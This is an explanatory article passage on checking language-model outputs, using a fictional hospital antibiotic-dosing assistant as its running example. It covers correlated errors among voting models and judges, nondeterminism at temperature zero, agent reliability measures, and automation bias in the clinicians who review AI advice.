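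Suppose a model reads the dose from a blurred scan of a doctor's letter three times and gets 250 mg, 500 mg and 750 mg. A vote can show that something is wrong but not which dose the doctor wrote, so the system can only hold the record back. If the model misses the relevant line, every later layer works without it. InfoQ found that the first extraction step limited how many good records the whole system could deliver.

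This is why InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the share of all records that come out usable, as well as accuracy. The stricter dose checker from the previous section raised accuracy but also withheld 45 correct doses. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice those missing doses.

Correcting an error requires a source that contains the right value. InfoQ also recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible, so that software copies the value from a table instead of the model writing it.

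### Looking up the dose

For the fictional antibiotic, a good lookup would take the drug's name and the patient's latest kidney test from the record, find the matching row in the hospital's formulary, and compare that row's dose with the assistant's. If the assistant wrote 500 mg and the row gives 250 mg, the software can stop the order and supply the right dose. A lookup by the drug's name alone would miss the error.

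A pass still means only that the dose fits the table and the record. If the hospital has not updated the table since new guidance lowered the dose to 200 mg, the lookup will approve 250 mg every time. The record can be out of date too. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have a kidney test on file from before their kidneys failed. The assistant recommends 500 mg based on the old result, the software finds 500 mg in the table for that same result, and all 20 wrong doses pass.

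A new blood test would catch the 20 cases. Running the lookup again, having a second model read the same record, or formally proving that the software always picks the correct row would catch none of them. The hospital could also have the software reject any kidney test more than two days old, which would catch many of these cases but would miss a recent test filed under the wrong patient's name.

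## Is an answer more likely to be true when several models agree?

A hospital could use majority voting, sending the same dosing question to several language models and accepting the answer that most of them give. Researchers call it self-consistency when the answers come from repeated runs of a single model. Either method helps only if the models or runs tend to be wrong on different questions.

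### Why voting works when errors are independent

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and an error by one says nothing about whether the others err. The majority is wrong only if at least two models are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five such models, the error rate falls to 0.9%. Errors that models tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors. If the models always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many models vote. Voting can also lower accuracy: if three independent models are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

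Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. There is less reason to expect independent failures from language models than from those students, because the models learn from much of the same text.

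### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. Consider only false claims. Let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two rates of false acceptance, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the rate we want. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of E₁ and E₂, and the covariance is their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

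rate at which both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218, so the second term is about 0.065ρ. The total can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5% of false claims.

| Overlap of errors | ρ | Both accept a false claim | Better checker's errors that the other catches |
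|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% |
| Largest possible | 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The two checkers are equally accurate in all three rows, but the number of wrong doses that pass both varies by a factor of ten. The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured for one kind of linear probe. For the models' written verdicts, the average was 0.25, which would give 2.1%.

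The tests covered 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five sets of claims. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false on three of the sets. On simple factual statements, the share was under 3%. Half the claims were false by design, so these shares would be lower where most claims are true. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

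Mixing model families did little to reduce joint false acceptance. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the rate rose slightly. The effect was small because about half of the joint errors came from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model errs. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A hospital would therefore learn much more by testing a particular pair on its own dosing questions than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

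Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using a checker from another model family than Gorbett and colleagues did. In Lu's study, the checkers judged answers written by models, and a model may be more likely to accept answers from its own family. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, so this bias could not arise.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring the overlap normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by giving both models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. Researchers can count these errors without knowing which statement is false.

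Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the contradiction check finds 6 shared errors. In the other 4 they both reject the true statement, and the check can't distinguish this from two correct answers. For example, two models that firmly accept 500 mg and firmly reject 250 mg would pass the check even if 250 mg were correct. On the three harder datasets, the check could certify as false only 2% to 11% of what a typical pair of models accepted.

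### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore still be poor checks on one another.

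Shared errors matter when one model grades another. A judge that marks answers against its own passes every wrong answer the two models share, and fails right answers to questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

A panel of judges only partly solves this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

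k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

where k is the number of judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases. Independent errors would have produced less than one.

### Votes that gained little

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether votes could replace a verifier on questions that are hard to check automatically. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open models and combined them using five rules, including a simple majority, votes weighted by stated confidence, and a method that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer.

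That last rule also asks voters to predict the vote. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they expect 92% to say so. "No" then gets 20% of the vote, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule works if the few who know the answer also know that most people will get it wrong.

None of the rules consistently beat a single answer. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so a majority was usually wrong too. The exam was built to favor questions that leading models got wrong, which makes it an unusually hard test for them. The surprisingly popular rule did so badly there that the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. But each benchmark had only 35 to 100 questions, too few to reliably detect a modest gain. On one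 set of factual questions, voting raised a model's accuracy from 74% to 80%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree only because of shared knowledge. They gave models strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this agreement, which shows that models have other tendencies in common. The test did not measure how often those tendencies cause errors on real questions. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a related conference paper, concludes that agreement does not prove an answer is true but may help to flag questions for extra checking.

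In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models and four options, some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

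Manrique and colleagues blame these correlated errors for the result. Unequal ability must also have contributed, because the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points above their average. Voting would have been a good choice only for someone who hadn't tested the models to find out which was best.

### Votes that beat other verifiers

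The best evidence that agreement between models makes an answer more likely to be true comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking one. In the "jury" method, four models from different companies each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work, and their most common answer decided which solution was picked.

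On 674 olympiad problems, the jury picked a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency and 62.2% for a model scoring its own solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the jury scored 96.6%, while four specially trained verifiers scored between 92.8% and 95.6%. The jury's lead over the best verifier could be due to chance, but the jury needed no training.

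The models' errors were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different companies, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. These differences affected results on 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, where 32 answers from one model reached 43% and one answer from each of four models reached 70%.

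Liu also looked at what happens if the jury answers only when all four models agree:

| Benchmark | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The jury was unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, so agreement is a very useful check there. In science and general knowledge, however, roughly a quarter or more of the unanimous answers were wrong. Liu found that the shared science errors came from every model applying the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's default unit. Giving a standard adult dose to a patient with failing kidneys would be the same kind of error.

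The science figures may not reflect normal use. Liu's jury got only about 37% of the GPQA questions right. That is very low for models of this strength, so something in the setup probably lowered their score.

### What separates the good votes from the bad

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes down to how many wrong answers are available. For a whole panel to agree on a wrong answer, every model has to be wrong and they all have to make the same choice. Liu's formula multiplies the chance of the first by sᴹ, where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose all four models are wrong on 10% of questions:

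- If s is 0.5, they unanimously agree on a wrong answer on 0.6% of questions.
- If s is 0.9, the figure is 6.6%.
- On yes-or-no questions s is 1, because there is only one wrong answer, and the figure is the full 10%.

A contest problem has thousands of possible wrong answers, so the wrong votes are spread among many answers and the right one stands out. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions as the most favorable setting for voting, but under Liu's formula they appear to be close to the least favorable. A dosing question falls between the two. The assistant could write any number, but the antibiotic comes in a few standard doses, and 500 mg is by far the most likely mistake.

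Whether voting appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Liu compared the jury mainly with methods that rely on one model or a trained verifier, whereas Manrique and colleagues compared their vote with the best of 15 models. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the best member of a very unequal panel. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models and found that a trio's vote was usually less accurate than its best member. On a hard set of questions, the average loss was 10 percentage points. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

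A vote is most likely to help when the models are about equally good, usually right, and from different developers, and when wrong answers can take many forms. A hospital can check the first two conditions on past cases. If one model is clearly the best, the hospital should probably use its answer and treat disagreement from the others as a reason to call the pharmacist.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

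If every model answers a question wrongly, choosing among their answers cannot produce a correct one. So if all the models fail on a share β of questions, the accuracy of a vote or a router (software that decides which model should answer) is at most 1 − β. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy.

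The correlation between pairs of models does not determine this limit. Chen's proof compares two cases, each with three models that are each wrong half the time. In the first, exactly two models are wrong on three-quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest, so the three are never all wrong on the same question. In the second, exactly one model is wrong on three-quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. Every pair of models has a correlation of zero in both cases. A hospital that wants to know how often all its models are wrong together therefore has to count those failures directly.

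The 5.2% figure probably overestimates the share of problems these models cannot solve. In Liu's test, Qwen3-235B produced at least one correct solution in 12 attempts on 98.6% of the full 500 problems, so it failed every attempt on only about 7. At least 10 of Chen's 17 problems were therefore solvable by a model like it, and a version of it was in Chen's pool. Chen left out models built for long reasoning and allowed one attempt per model, and strict grading may have rejected some correct answers.

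A comparison on science questions is more reliable. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, all 18 models tested got the same 10 wrong. Given four options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck. Doctors rarely give the assistant a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model in a panel would give them a wrong answer.

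### How debate can spread a mistake

In a debate, models see one another's answers and can change their own. This is meant to help correct answers spread, and some earlier studies reported higher accuracy. Hu tested how models respond to the majority alone. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of its peers' answers without any arguments or evidence, and then answered again.

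In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. When the summary showed that three peers had all chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer. Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all gave the wrong answer as when the peers were divided.

A group's final answer depended mostly on its members' initial answers. On TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. When a minority had the right answer, the majority outvoted it in at least 71% of cases. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 or hiding how confident the others were made no difference. Mixed groups scored 60% to 66%, while their best members scored 71% to 77%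 alone.

A filter could solve the problem by blocking only the harmful changes of answer, those where the first answer was right, but it would need a signal of whether that answer was correct. Hu estimates that the signal would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent the collapse, and the best signals in these models reached 0.89.

The groups were small and mostly made up of models from the same family. Hu did not test debates in which models look up evidence, and expects a group to do better if one model brings in new information. For example, a model that retrieved the patient's kidney test would give the others a reason to change their answer, which a vote count does not provide.

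Suppose a hospital asks six models for the kidney patient's dose, and four answer 500 mg while two answer 250 mg. If those two then change their answers to match the majority, the doctor sees six models agree on the wrong dose. The original split would have been a good reason to call the pharmacist, so the hospital should record every model's answer before showing any model the others' answers.

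## Why does the same question get a different answer on another run?

A single model can also disagree with itself. If two doctors ask the hospital assistant for the same patient's dose and get 250 mg and 500 mg, several things may have changed in between. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort such differences by where they enter the system and by what it would take to replay the first answer. For the hospital, the main ones are these:

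| Source | What changed between the two requests | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software's random pick among possible tokens | The random seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of picks |
| Server arithmetic | The other requests the server was handling | Software whose arithmetic does not depend on them |
| Model version | The provider updated or reconfigured the model | The old version |
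| Context | The assistant retrieved a different guideline | The exact text the model received |
| Tools and live data | A new kidney test reached the patient's record | A copy of what each tool returned |

Some of this variation is useful, since the answer should change when a new kidney test result arrives. An update to the model is more troubling because the hospital may not know about it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent 400 requests to one hosted model, and the responses carried 48 different "system fingerprints", codes that identify the configuration behind a response. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model itself changed, but someone who repeats a question can't assume that the same configuration will produce the answer.

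Small differences can grow when the model works as an agent, where software lets it take actions such as searching a database or placing an order. One different token can lead to a different search, and the model then continues from those results.

### Why the order of addition matters

Even at a temperature of zero, which removes the random pick, the same question often gets different answers on different runs because of how computers round numbers.

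Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 10.0 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts with 10.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

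The model gives each possible token a score before turning the scores into probabilities, and at temperature zero the software picks the token with the highest score. Suppose that the sum above is the score for 250 mg, and that 500 mg scores 10.1 either way:

| Order of addition | Score for 250 mg | Score for 500 mg | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10.0 | 10.1 | 500 mg |
| Small numbers first | 10.2 | 10.1 | 250 mg |

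Three digits is not far from reality. A common format for running language models, bfloat16, stores numbers to between two and three decimal digits.

The order can change because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Its software looks for the fastest way to split up each sum, and the fastest way depends on the size of the batch. The doctor's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

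Batch size changes a model's choice of token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 changed, all where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Such near-ties made up only 4.3% of the choices. With the more precise 32-bit number format, no choices changed.

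A long answer contains hundreds of token choices, though, and once one token differs, the model continues from different text. In a test on school mathematics problems, over half the written solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions.

### One thousand answers at temperature zero

People often attribute this variation to graphics processors (GPUs) running thousands of calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) quotes one version of this explanation, which applies it to any neural network calculation on a modern GPU.

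The same question can get a different answer because the server processes it alongside other users' requests, which vary unpredictably. This happens on ordinary processors as well as GPUs. The order in which GPU calculations finish is usually not the cause. Some GPU operations do depend on that order, but a language model doesn't normally use them to produce text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two grids of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it also returns exactly the same outputs.

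To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The company then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch, a property called batch invariance. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

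Most of the 80 versions probably differed in harmless ways. For example, Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's final answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Batch invariance costs speed, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with an improved component. Later versions did better:

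- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.
- Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over several GPUs. The deterministic modes built into two such programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, after they had tuned it to the expected traffic.
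- *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard arithmetic and fixes the batch at 256 places instead, which wastes computation when few people are using the server.

Run-to-run variation at temperature zero therefore results from engineers' choice to favor speed and isn't inherent to neural networks. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reach the same conclusion after finding that the operation that varied with batch size on Nvidia's GPUs gave identical results on Apple's. They also warn that variation can disappear by accident. On an Nvidia GPU, one model's scores didn't depend on the batch for texts of 512 tokens, but did for texts of 384 tokens at some batch sizes. A hospital that tested only one text length could wrongly conclude that its assistant always gives the same answer to the same question.

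A hospital that runs its own model can hold these things constant, at least until it changes its hardware or software, but one that uses a hosted model usually can't. In *Instability Floors*, setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between runs for three of the four models running on the researchers' own computer. Answers from the hosted model with the 48 fingerprints still disagreed in 22 of 960 comparisons.

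### Different orders for the same patient

Differences in what a system does matter more than differences in wording. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested for differences in action using MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which a model looks up patients in a copy of a hospital record system and places orders. The researchers chose 50 tasks that could involve an order or a new entry, such as requesting a referral or recording a blood pressure. They ran each task five times with identical inputs on two models, at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs.

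Both models were small. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion, and the researchers compressed both to fit on a consumer graphics card. The table counts tasks out of 50 (an "order" here includes a new entry in the record):

| | Qwen, T = 0.05 | Qwen, T = 0.7 | Llama, T = 0.05 | Llama, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placed an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
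| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed an order, others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Benchmark's pass or fail also changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks in which it placed any. In 28 of them, the clinical content differed, meaning a medical code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. In one task, the patient's blood pressure was 118 over 77. One run recorded "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. Another recorded 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third recorded 77 under the diastolic code. In a task about magnesium, one run requested a gram of medication and another only recorded an observation.

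The differences in address matter too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses that the models had used on the record server, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. During the benchmark, however, no order reaches the server, and the software reports success for any order it can read, so the model gets no error that would prompt it to try again.

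In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed between runs but the benchmark result was the same all five times. Across all four settings, this happened in 38 tasks, 36 of which failed on every run. The other two passed on every run, and their orders differed only in the label attached to the same procedure code, so what the model ordered did not change.

The study therefore shows that weak models fail in different ways from run to run, but not that a capable model would succeed inconsistently. Bellibatlu and colleagues say a frontier model might show none of this variation.

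*Instability Floors* includes somewhat stronger models. It tested six models on six yes-or-no decisions for each of 16 invented patients, such as whether to send the patient to intensive care. Two runs of the same model disagreed on 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions, depending on the model. The models with the lowest and highest disagreement rates were the two smallest of known size, so size does not explain the difference. The rate was 8.7% for a hosted model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5.

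Haiku gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. Its disagreement rate was highest, at 17.9%, on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. The researchers had given it no criteria for that decision, so a clearer instruction might have removed some of the variation. Taking a majority vote over five runs lowered Haiku's overall disagreement rate to 5.3%.

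### Repeated runs on leading models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the best available in spring 2026. In one set of tasks, GAIA, agents answer questions by browsing the web and working with files. In the other, taken from τ-bench, they handle airline customers' requests. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

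They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task by

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of its runs that succeed, and averaged this over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs score 0.36.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent would score 0.829 if it had the same outcome in all five runs on 19 of the tasks and one run that differed from the other four on each of the other 7.

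Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* concludes from results like these that accuracy is rising while reliability barely improves. On GAIA, it found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The airline figures look somewhat better for customers. Outcome consistency counts a task that always fails as perfectly consistent. GPT-5.5 succeeded much more often than GPT-5.2 and varied slightly less, so it probably completed many more tasks every time. Even so, a leading model handled some identical requests correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

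### Succeeding every time

Shunyu Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench in 2024, proposed a measure that gives no credit for consistent failure. It is called pass^k, and it is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If a task succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

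and a benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

Suppose the hospital assistant gives the right dose 95% of the time. Its score over five runs depends on how the errors are spread over the patients:

| Pattern | One run | All 5 right (pass^5) | All 20 right (pass^20) | At least 1 of 5 right (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance for every patient | 95% | 77% | 36% | over 99.99% |
| Always right for 90% of patients, right half the time for 10% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 99.7% |
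| Always right for 95% of patients, always wrong for 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If a system is 95% accurate on a single run, its pass^5, the chance that it answers a question correctly on all five runs, is between 77% and 95%. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show where in this range the system falls, so a hospital has to run each test question several times to find out.

If the errors are random, any patient could get a wrong dose, and one successful trial run is little evidence that the next will succeed. But asking again then helps, because a second answer will usually differ from a wrong first one, and a vote over several runs will remove most errors. Methods such as semantic entropy also use this variation to flag doubtful answers.

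If the same 5% of patients always get the wrong dose, asking again doesn't help, because every run repeats the error. But such errors are easier to find in advance. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can debug a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around them. If the hospital discovers that the assistant always gets the dose wrong for patients with kidney disease, it can send all of them to the pharmacist. This works only if somebody tests the assistant on such patients and knows the right dose.

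Real systems mix the two patterns, and the fixed pattern may be common. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka's own study of office tasks, describes agents' failures as mostly stable and reports that models from rival laboratories failed the same task in the same way. Haiku also made the same clinical decision on every run in most cases, although that study did not test whether the decisions were right.

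A higher pass^k doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong doses. Suppose each patient needs the assistant's recommendation on five days. At 95% accuracy, 100 patients receive about 25 wrong recommendations, whether the errors are random or fixed. Random errors are spread over about 23 patients, nearly all of whom get just one, while fixed errors give the same 5 patients the wrong dose every day. For a drug that builds up when the kidneys are failing, five wrong doses in a row could well be more dangerous than one wrong dose for each of five patients, even though the fixed pattern has the better pass^5.

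### The case for determinism, and its limits

Determinism helps with testing because a developer can reproduce a wrong dose and confirm that a fix works. If the system varies, a correct dose on the next run may be due to chance. Determinism also makes two versions of a model easier to compare. When server load alone can change 33 answers, a similar number of changes after an update may have nothing to do with the update.

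Determinism also helps auditors and investigators. Xin and colleagues point out that an auditor can check a provider's work by rerunning a request, but only if the output should match exactly. If a wrong dose harms a patient, investigators can replay the request that led to it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that investigators would also need the model version, the full prompt and everything the tools returned. A hospital that wants to reconstruct incidents therefore has to save these for every request. Aviation and rail standards already require predictable behavior from safety software, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

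A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. *Same Patient, Different Order* includes ten tasks that asked two models, Qwen and Llama, to record an observation. At the lower temperature, each model's orders were identical across all five runs of every task, but Qwen passed every run and Llama failed every run. At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied between runs in all ten tasks, but its pass rate rose to 28%.

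A deterministic assistant also repeats its answer only when the input is exactly the same. One doctor may type "dose for CrCl 20?", using the abbreviation for a measure of kidney function, and another may write the question as a full sentence. The assistant can give them different doses, and if it does, it will do so every time they enter those same words. If the software adds the current time to each prompt, even the same question becomes a different input each time.

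Rabanser and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by rewriting each task five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. On the airline tasks, rewording reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 13% but didn't reduce GPT-5.5's. That is progress, but GPT-5.5 may still have handled some requests differently depending on the wording, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others.

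Setting the temperature to zero can also hide doubt, because every doctor sees the answer 500 mg even if another dose was almost as likely. Fixing the random seed has a similar effect during testing. As Bellibatlu and colleagues note, five runs with the same seed repeat a single draw, so they can't show what else the assistant might have answered.

A hospital can sample varied answers and still reproduce each one later. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, and the same input and seed then give the same output even above temperature zero. The hospital could ask the model for each dose five times, using five different seeds, and save the seeds. If the answers split between 250 mg and 500 mg, the software would send the order to the pharmacist. An investigator could later regenerate all five answers exactly.

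## How well do people catch the errors?

Most of the hospital's safeguards end by sending a doubtful dose to the pharmacist. To catch an error, the pharmacist needs time to check the dose and enough knowledge to see that 500 mg is too much for a patient with failing kidneys. They also need evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the patient's latest blood test, and the authority to refuse the order, which colleagues and managers can weaken. Errors also have to turn up often enough to keep the pharmacist looking for them, but they become rarer as the hospital improves its assistant.

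### Why attention fades

Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, quotes its warning that even highly motivated people in vigilance experiments could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Operators also lose the practice and feedback that keep their knowledge fresh, so they may be less able to step in when they notice a fault.

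Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. Complacency, a related failing, is watching a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace both to attention. Both appear when people are doing several tasks at once, as hospital pharmacists nearly always are. They affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not remove them.

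Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument to AI in a 2023 article, *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. She argues that automation makes people worse at making up for its shortcomings, and that AI adds new difficulties because people struggle to understand its limits and judge its reliability. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presents her argument as five paradoxes.

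### Doctors who saw wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ordinary references. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which recommendations each participant had received scored the answers.

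| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

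The course did not fully protect the doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that compared decisions made with and without AI. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

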